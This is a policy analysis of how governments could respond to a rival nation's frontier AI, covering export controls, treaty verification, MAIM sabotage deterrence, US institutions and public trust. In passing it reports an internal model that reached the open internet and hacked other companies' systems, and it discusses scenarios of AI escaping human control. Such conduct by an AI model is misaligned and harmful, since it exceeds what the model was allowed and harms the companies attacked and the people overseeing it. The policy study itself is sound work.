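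The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A company can block an account in minutes, but any benefit appears only in the rival's next model. The copiers have already prepared for altered answers with software that checks the quality of what they receive. Mistakes would also hurt honest customers. If a service with ten million accounts wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would give 10,000 of them worse answers without telling them.

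Distillation helps a company catch up with a stronger model, but it is much less useful for overtaking one. Blocking it would do little to stop a Chinese lab that had already taken the lead.

### Chip export controls

Export controls affect the rival more directly, because they limit the computing power it can buy. The United States has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, along with much of the equipment for making them. The controls are partly effective because few companies make the chips or the equipment. A rival with fewer chips has to train smaller models or train for longer, and it can run fewer copies of the finished model.

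Suppose the controls leave a Chinese lab with a fifth of an American lab's computing power, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability each year. If the Chinese lab never got more chips, it would match the American lab's capability about 2.3 years later, when the computing needed had fallen to a fifth. CAISI and AISI measured actual lags of about four to eight months in 2026. The controls may well have slowed Chinese labs, but the labs have evidently made up much of the difference in other ways, such as better engineering, distillation, chips bought before the controls, and smuggling.

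The best evidence that US chip export controls hurt Chinese AI companies is a 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek nevertheless trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The US government banned the H800 a year after those rules took effect, but DeepSeek already had its chips.

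Smuggling weakens the controls further. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips to report their own location. One way is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip was supposed to be in Malaysia but was actually in Beijing, its reply would reach a server in Kuala Lumpur too late. But the method can't find a chip whose owner has disconnected it, and it does nothing about the older chips already in China.

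The US government has also repeatedly reversed its policy on chip exports. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which was much more powerful than the chips the rules had allowed. In November 2026 his administration tightened the restrictions again, just before he met Xi in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the summit left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. A Chinese company that expects the rules to tighten will stockpile chips whenever they loosen, so each reversal weakens the next round of controls.

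Export controls have drawbacks beyond Nvidia's lost sales. In October 2025 China responded to wider American controls by announcing sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both sides then suspended their measures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the newest chip curbs as one of several threats to the détente, which the hotline also depends on. Export controls also guarantee Chinese firms a market for home-made chips, so the United States could eventually have no chips worth withholding.

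New chip controls stop legal sales at once, but their effect on the rival builds up over a year or more, as it fails to replace and add to its chips. They are a poor response to a warning that a Chinese lab is three months from a dangerous capability, though they might have been a good one two years earlier.

### What a verified limit would need

The most ambitious peaceful option is a treaty in which both countries agree not to build certain systems. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a voluntary halt because armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

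Inspectors would have to establish where the chips are, what the known chips are doing, and whether anyone has a hidden site. Finding hidden sites is part of the observability problem. For the known chips, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023. The developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals during training. An inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns the training for each, and checks that the results match the saved copies. If a developer had lied about 5% of the intervals, an inspector who checked 60 of them would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one lie. The same training step can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

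The inspector would also see the developer's most valuable secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the developer has complied. But both governments would have to trust that system, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

Even two willing governments would need time to agree on a treaty. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as a model of deliberate restraint, took two and a half years to negotiate. Both countries could check compliance largely by satellite, since missile defence sites are large and distinctive. An AI treaty would need far more intrusive inspections. Chinese models have been trailing American ones by months, so if work on verification started only after a warning, it would probably finish too late.

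### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties will fail without a threat of force behind them. In March 2025 they set out a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a rival close to superintelligence might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control, which could let it dominate all the others. Other states therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, whichever outcome they expect. Since every government can follow this reasoning, one tempted to race for dominance should expect sabotage and hold back.

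The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would strike back. But a state retaliates with nuclear weapons after it has been attacked, while under MAIM it must act on a forecast.

The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions, starting with spying on a project's messages and staff. The second step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the data centre or its power plants. At the top of the ladder, the state attacks many data centres or threatens things unrelated to AI.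 The paper considers missile strikes probably unnecessary.

On this account, MAIM is already the default because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. A company could put its data centre deep underground to protect it from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could attack before it was finished.

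The paper also proposes measures to keep the standoff stable. States should make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. States should also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody destroys an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. The standoff is meant to buy time for verification and is not expected to last for decades.

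### When would sabotage pay?

A simple rule shows what a government would have to believe before it carried out the threat. Let p be the chance that the rival's project succeeds if left alone, s the chance that sabotage prevents this, L the loss if the project succeeds, and C the cost of retaliation. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it sabotages the project, its expected loss is p × (1 − s) × L + C. Sabotage is the better choice when the first figure is larger, which happens when

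p × s × L > C.

With L = 100, C = 20 and s = 0.5, p must exceed 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.4. The threshold changes quickly with the other figures:

| Chance that sabotage works (s) | Cost of retaliation (C) | Loss if the project succeeds (L) | Sabotage pays if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 100 | never |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100 | 0.10 |
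| 0.5 | 60 | 100 | never |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 0.67 |

The last row shows the effect of good defences. A country that has repaired its software and stocked its hospitals loses less if the rival succeeds, so it needs to be surer of the danger before attacking.

A government would have to estimate p from intelligence, and a single warning may not be enough. In the earlier example of a warning framework, an alarm was right only about 30% of the time, which is below the 40% threshold. A second, independent alarm would raise the figure above the threshold, to about 77%. But a rival close to a dangerous capability might still fail to reach it, so p would be somewhat lower than either figure.

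The rule compares sabotage only with doing nothing, and a government usually has better alternatives. It also treats C as known. A covert cyberattack that looks like an ordinary failure might do the government little harm, whereas a missile strike on a nuclear power could lead to far more harm than any project was likely to cause. Still, the rule is useful for testing a threat. If the rival can see that sabotage would leave the government worse off than doing nothing, it has little reason to believe the threat, and MAIM won't deter it.

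### Would the threat work?

Delaney divides MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the target. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that, if China expected this, it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

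These are one researcher's judgements, and the 25% understates MAIM's effectiveness if the aim is only delay. It is the chance that there is a delay and the United States also gives in. Delaney's second claim already includes a delay of at least six months, so on his figures the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

Critics doubt that anyone could say where the line for an attack is. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but an AI project gets more dangerous by degrees. Even AI that improves itself, the most obvious candidate for a red line, would probably arrive gradually. A developer could add a few more chips each month and never give its rival a clear moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should say in advance how they would escalate and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Delaney adds that a vague line can still deter. Russia doesn't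 know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would get a plane shot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that none would. A few small cyberattacks could also show where the line was before any missile strike.

This works only if the target recognises the small attacks as a warning. The MAIM paper recommends covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which gives the attacker cover. But a company that blames its own software has received no warning and will try again, so the same attack can't easily both delay a project secretly and send a message. Once companies expect sabotage, they may also blame a foreign government for a training run that failed by accident.

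A developer could also make itself a harder target by spreading the work over several sites. If attacks on five sites each have an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of disabling all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With L = 100 and C = 20, the threshold for p rises from 0.25 to 0.61. The paper's reply is that fortifying a project takes a great deal of money and time. Delaney similarly argues that the largest projects are still very concentrated, and that the other side might catch up while the leader was moving its work underground or dispersing it. This argument is good for 2026, but it would be weaker if better algorithms let smaller sites do the same work.

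Escalation is the most serious worry. The governments most likely to use MAIM on each other have nuclear weapons, and AI data centres also serve their economies and armed forces. An attack meant to stop one training run could shut down hospitals, banks or military systems, and the victim might think it was the start of a war. Delaney thinks fear of this could stop China from acting at all, especially if Washington had publicly promised to retaliate. Remote data centres and a larger arsenal of cyberattacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would reduce the danger but can't remove it, because the victim decides how to respond. Delaney thinks American leaders might refuse to give in simply because it would look weak.

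The damage from sabotage also has to last. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and by 2013 had more at the site than ever. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret weapons programme. Syria, by contrast, is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. An AI developer might recover faster than any of these programmes, because it can keep copies of its weights and code elsewhere and its researchers would still know what they had learned. Losing a large stock of chips would set it back more, particularly if export controls kept it from replacing them.

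If a government lost 20 each time it attacked, and each attack delayed the project by six months, a three-year delay would take six attacks and a loss of 120, more than the loss of 100 they were meant to prevent. A single six-month delay can still be worthwhile, because that is about as long as Chinese models have trailed American ones, and a government already repairing its networks could use the time to finish.

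MAIM also conflicts with the milder measures. A government that guards its companies' model weights well enough to keep out the best foreign spies also stops the rival from seeing what those companies are doing and from quietly sabotaging them. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM should therefore oppose the highest level of security, so that rivals can watch and won't need missiles. Few governments would accept this, because it would mean leaving their most valuable technology open to theft in the hope of reassuring a rival.

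### After the weights are public

None of these options can recall a model whose weights are already public. A missile can destroy the data centre where it was trained, but not the copies on thousands of other computers. Chip controls may limit how many copies a foreign user can run, and blocking distillation may delay the next model. A treaty could bind the developer but not everyone who had downloaded the files.

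A government may have only days to prevent the release of a model's weights. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. That was far too little time to impose export controls or negotiate a treaty, and Kimi K3 was not nearly dangerous enough to justify an attack. Washington could have asked Beijing to make the company wait, but in July the two governments had not yet agreed to set up a hotline.

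## Which institutions, people and legal powers are needed, and which exist?

A government with four days to act on a model like Kimi K3 has to rely on the offices, laws and experts cleared to read secret reports that it already has, because it can't add any in that time. The table divides responding to a rival's AI into six functions and describes the state of each in the United States in early December 2026.

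| Function | Who does it now | What is missing | What has been proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting intelligence on foreign AI | ODNI sets priorities; the NSA, CIA and others collect | A public deadline or budget; staff lost in 2025 | A tracking team at ODNI; one joint organisation for Chinese technology |
| Testing models | CAISI; the NSA for classified tests of hacking ability | A law establishing CAISI, a permanent director, money | 184 staff and $84 million a year for CAISI |
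| Joining secret and company information | Several agencies, each for part of it | A shared centre, above all for biological threats | A fusion centre, or CAISI as the central hub |
| Deciding | The president, advised by the National Security Council | Agreed triggers and quick technical advice | A rapid assessment council; a reserve of cleared experts; contingency plans |
| Warning industry | CISA, the FBI and the NSA | A federal duty on AI companies to report incidents | Reporting laws; an information-sharing centre for AI threats |
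| Running the emergency | CISA, the FBI and ODNI for cyberattacks; the health department for epidemics | A public plan for an emergency caused by AI | Updated playbooks, regular exercises, reviews afterwards |

At least one agency already works on every function. The gaps are mostly in money, staff, legal authority and agreement about who leads.

### A testing centre without a law behind it

CAISI has produced much of the best public evidence on Chinese models with very little money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. IFP puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years.

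IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan asks of it. The estimate assumes that each employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary civil-service scale in Washington, and multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the centre's other running costs. It then adds 10% for overhead, and 18% on top of that for outside contracts and computing. With the 184 staff that IFP recommends, this gives

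184 × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million.

Computing accounts for less than $6 million of this. That looks low, since a model's score depends partly on how much computing the testers let it use.

IFP also estimated that a smaller version of CAISI would cost $26 million. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, but could do little to help intelligence agencies decide what information to collect. The full version could help them plan their collection on foreign AI projects. For a government worried about a rival, that help may be the best reason to pay for the full version, because CAISI can't test a model that a Chinese company hasn't released.

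The administration has asked Congress for roughly the smaller version, requesting $28 million for CAISI in 2027, up from $11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut total funding for the laboratories of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, from $844 million to $729 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and that Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who questioned him, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

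Congress did not create CAISI, so a commerce secretary can change its mission or close it. Obernolte's bill would put the centre into law, and the House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

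It is unclear how much CAISI is allowed to publish. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote a letter objecting that the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the restriction may apply mainly to American models.

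Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money. IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size, but also wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. CAISI can have both independence and that direct line if the official can act on its results but can't edit them.

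### The June order and memorandum

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA the leading role in judging how dangerous a model is. It gave several agencies until 1 August to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that it creates no compulsory licensing.

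It also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and owners of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would stop different groups from searching the same software, check the flaws they find, and decide which repairs to release first. If it works, it would ease the backlog that Project Glasswing exposed. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools.

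The order doesn't mention CAISI, although it requires the agencies to consult the director of NIST. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), officials had told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. A voluntary scheme doesn't cover any large developer that declines to take part. And if the government's own systems hold details of the most capable models and the worst software flaws, foreign spies will want to break into them.

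Only some parts of the order, such as the repairs and defensive tools, help against a rival's AI. A Chinese company has no reason to volunteer for American tests, so the NSA would have to wait until it could get the weights to test the model. Because the NSA's test is classified, a power company might never learn the result.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. One paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directly addresses foreign AI. It makes collecting and analysing intelligence on threatening foreign AI a priority for the Director of National Intelligence, and requires the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. Most of the memorandum's other tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but this paragraph sets none.

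The memorandum also called for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon to form partnerships with willing AI companies by early October. The government would share intelligence about threats, help vet staff and help stop distillation. This could improve security at the companies a rival most wants to steal from, but again only if they agree to take part.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with failures of AI systems and attacks on them. That definition doesn't cover an attack by a rival's AI on a power grid, but a classified annex due by early September may cover such attacks.

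### Fewer staff, and some useful laws

The agencies that would use these instructions shrank in 2025. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of ODNI, announced that she would cut its staff by more than 40%, arguing that it had become bloated and duplicated other agencies' work. CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during the year. The NSA, whose size is secret, set out to cut about 2,000 civilian employees. These figures don't show how many of the people who left worked on AI or China, and an agency can protect its work on one subject while cutting others.

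Gabbard's reorganisation also affected the government's plan for responding to a serious cyberattack. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security (now through CISA) helps the victims, and a cyber intelligence centre at ODNI brings together what the agencies know. Gabbard folded that centre, along with the one for biological and other weapons threats, into other parts of ODNI. Staff there may still do the centre's work, but the AI fusion centre that some people now call for would partly recreate what the government had just dismantled.

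American law gives the government more power over a rival's cyberattacks than over the rival's AI models. A 2018 law lets the president order Cyber Command to disrupt an ongoing campaign of cyberattacks by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Commerce Department can also ban technology from companies that a hostile government controls, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could try to ban a Chinese AI service in the same way, but a ban on downloaded model weights would be much harder to enforce.

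### What experts asked for in 2024

Many of today's proposals resemble earlier ones. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: a powerful AI escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and someone getting past a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. It recommended that the government follow AI progress more closely, spot threats earlier, and write response plans for the worst cases.

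President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The government has since adopted part of what Wasil and colleagues wanted, though not necessarily because of their paper. The June order provides for early testing, but only of hacking abilities and only if the developer agrees. The memorandum offers companies help against theft. Neither document sets up a test for models that could help make biological weapons, and the government has no public response plan for an AI that escapes control. The rush of meetings in April suggests that officials also had no plan ready for a sudden jump in hacking ability. IFP reports that the White House hastily formed a task force and that CISA still had no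 access to Mythos weeks after its release.

### How a fusion centre would work

Suppose an American AI company notices a dozen accounts asking how to make a virus spread more easily, with the question split into harmless-looking parts. In the same week, the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign military laboratory is trying a new model on the same problem. Neither can see what the other has found, so each has only weak evidence. In a fusion centre, analysts with security clearances would see both and could tell the company what to look for next.

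Hersman argues that the need is greatest in biology. Companies and agencies already have ways to share unclassified information about cyberattacks. They have nothing comparable for biological threats, where the most useful intelligence is among the most secret. Hersman expects models to reach dangerous levels of biological skill faster than institutions can adapt.

Supporters of a central hub disagree about where to put it. Rosen and Covino prefer ODNI, because it already handles secret intelligence, and would have CAISI bring in information from companies. IFP wants CAISI to be the government's main centre of AI expertise, with the Commerce Department leading on frontier AI. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) proposes making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. Companies may speak more freely to a standards body like CAISI than to an intelligence agency. But CAISI would need many more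 people with security clearances, and some of the companies' best researchers are foreigners who couldn't get them.

Under Rosen and Covino's plan, ODNI would also send warnings to AI officers in other agencies and to industry, in versions they are allowed to read. In the virus example, a company that makes DNA to order needs to know which sequences to refuse, but not how the NSA got the messages. Somebody has to write that shorter warning within hours, but analysts are often reluctant to release anything that might expose a source.

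### Experts on call

Rosen and Covino also propose a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts whom the government would vet and clear in advance. If an AI incident passed an agreed level of severity, a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) could call up the experts it needed to advise on the danger and the planned response. Such a council could have run Amazon's prompts on other models in June, before the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline.

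The government has to give the experts security clearances before a warning comes, because a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by about four to eight months, so an expert recruited after a warning might start work at about the time the rival caught up.

The June memorandum adopted a version of the reserve. It gave the government's personnel office until early October to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. The office might meet that requirement just by holding a planning meeting. The memorandum didn't create anything like REACT.

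A reserve would face conflicts of interest. The people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that sell them, or own shares in those companies. An OpenAI engineer might be the best person to judge a Chinese model but a poor choice to judge one of Anthropic's. Rosen and Covino propose appointing the experts as special government employees, who are normally limited to 130 days a year and must follow ethics rules. In a crisis that affected every company, the reserve's members might also be busy defending their own employers.

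### Incident reports and the three bills

A law that makes American companies report dangerous incidents can also give the government more time to prepare for foreign models. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. According to IFP, June's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can speed up or automate AI research. IFP notes that neither California's law nor New York's would have made OpenAI disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

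By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest bill on safety standards, because it sets no binding federal ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm others without being instructed to, and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

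Any of these measures would have given the June shutdown of Mythos a firmer legal basis than export controls did. Placing evaluators inside American companies would probably help most against a rival, because they could see an ability months before its release and give the government time to prepare for a foreign copy. The power to block a model would help much less, because a Chinese developer can publish weights without US approval. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, more than twice the longest recent estimate of China's lag.

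### What exercises have found

CNAS recommends that the government write contingency plans for particular AI risks, rehearse them with companies and nonprofits, and review its performance after every real incident. It also wants AI companies to help update CISA's playbooks, the step-by-step instructions agencies follow in a cyberattack. A plan for the release of a dangerous Chinese model might assign in advance the tasks of downloading and testing it, phoning the electricity companies, and contacting Beijing. Officials could still depart from the plan, but they wouldn't first have to settle who was in charge.

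CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024 and a second that September, both with AI companies. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. Like the June memorandum's definition, the playbook deals mainly with these attacks rather than with harm that AI systems cause.

The research exercises described earlier tested officials' judgement more than their procedures. A testing body would have helped the European players, and a fusion centre might have helped the players in the Los Angeles scenario identify the attacker sooner. But no new office would have settled the disagreements over the secret Chinese programme, because the players who disagreed already had the same facts.

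Exercises help only if somebody acts on the results. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic beginning in China. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and states struggled to get equipment. Officials had a draft report on these problems in October 2019, but many of the problems recurred a few months later in the response to COVID-19. Britain had a similar experience with Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for pandemic flu.

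### The AI Force and the Accord

On 19 September, Trump announced an "AI Force" in a post that also called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). By 4 October it had become the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force rather than the new branch of the armed forces that the first name had suggested. Its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

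The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report is due around the start of February 2027. It will consult groups including AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). So far its job is to write a report, although its members are senior enough to act on what they learn.

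Clayton now oversees the agencies that assess China's AI and leads the work on AI policy. This could speed up decisions after a warning, but it could also distort the warning, since an official who has defended a policy has a reason to prefer intelligence that supports it. Analysts who believe that a Chinese laboratory is close to superintelligence would be reporting to a president who has publicly dismissed the danger.

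On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord asks each company to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any hacking the company didn't intend. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. All of them should report to an independent committee of the company's board.

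The Accord is two pages long and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Mascellino, the reports go to each company's own directors, not to the government. The administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies comply. If they comply, American models will be harder to misuse and perhaps less likely to escape. But no Chinese company signed, and the Accord gives the government no new information about a rival.

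### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain spends much more on testing for its size than the United States does. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match AISI's share of the national budget, about ten times what IFP is asking for. AISI has no legal right to demand a model, so its access depends on developers and, as it learned in June, on Washington. In an emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious harm, for example by cutting off energy or communications. An AI-enabled attack on the power grid could qualify. These powers are untested in practice, since no government has ever used them, even during COVID-19.

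The European Union has the strongest law on foreign models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model and report serious incidents to the European Commission, even if the company is Chinese or American. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate models itself from August 2026 and order them off the European market. But the EU has delayed key provisions after complaints from industry, according to Axios. The law doesn't cover a model that its developer never offers in Europe, which was part of the problem with Mythos. Member states also retain control of intelligence and most emergency services, so the Commission would learn of a secret Chinese project only if a member state told it.

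China's government has more control over its own developers. Since 2023 companies have had to register many generative AI services and submit security assessments before offering them to the public. The national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks. The registration rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and none of these measures helps Beijing learn what is happening inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell from the published plan whether Chinese officials have rehearsed for an attack by an American model.

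### The case against building more

A new warning centre will produce false alarms. If 20 companies must report anything suspicious, and each has a 5% chance of sending a false report in a given month, the chance of at least one false report that month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is tolerable if the first response is to collect more evidence, as it was with the air samples of 1949, but dangerous if officials feel they must do something dramatic each time. A centre whose budget depends on finding threats may encourage such reactions.

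After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security paid for dozens of fusion centres across the country to combine local and federal intelligence on terrorism. In 2012 a Senate investigation examined 13 months of their reports and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. Many were late or useless, and some may have violated the privacy of innocent people. The department's estimates of what it had spent ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. These centres were scattered and handled mostly local tips, so a single national centre with access to AI companies might do better. But its founders would need to decide at the start what would count as success.

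An office that can see every company's unreleased models and order them offline could also abuse that power, by favouring the president's friends or punishing a company that refused a military contract. After 2026, this fear is plausible. IFP itself warns against creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Courts, inspectors and published criteria would reduce the risk, but they would also slow the office down.

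Agencies may also hinder one another. The NSA and CAISI both test models for hacking. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse for software flaws, while CISA keeps its own list of them. Clayton's task force and the president's council of science advisers are each writing a report on AI's risks. A fusion centre, a rapid assessment council and a regulator would compete with all of these for the same few experts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios in June that the administration's AI policy was already at risk from "a talent exodus" and from sudden changes in the president's views.

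The duplication argument is strongest against new offices and weakest against more money for CAISI, which already has testers and a working relationship with Britain. It is also weak against a reserve list and a rehearsed plan, which need little permanent staff and give nobody new powers. A fusion centre is harder to justify until somebody decides which existing bodies it would replace. The argument doesn't apply to biology, where companies and government have no established channel to duplicate.

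## Who trusts governments with this, and should AI companies rely on them?

A government needs some public trust to act on a secret warning, because it will be asking people to make sacrifices for reasons it can't fully explain. AI companies also have to decide how far to trust the government. If their managers think it can't handle a rival's AI, they may try to stay ahead of the rival themselves, even if going that fast is risky.

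### What people think of governments and AI

In the first half of 2025, the American pollster Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. IT-Online, a technology news site, gives the sample as 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus 3,605 and 5,023 adults in two American surveys. The table combines results from *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) and *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Each median is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked.

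| Who would regulate AI | Trust, median | Don't trust, median | Americans who trust | Americans who don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's own country | 55% | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Much of this trust seems to follow political loyalty. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party trusted their country more than other people did. In the United States, 54% of Republicans trusted the government on AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. Probably few of these people knew much about what American regulators could do.

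American polls from 2026 found little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, but a wish for it to do more. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that in January, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in earlier polls since 2023. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do.

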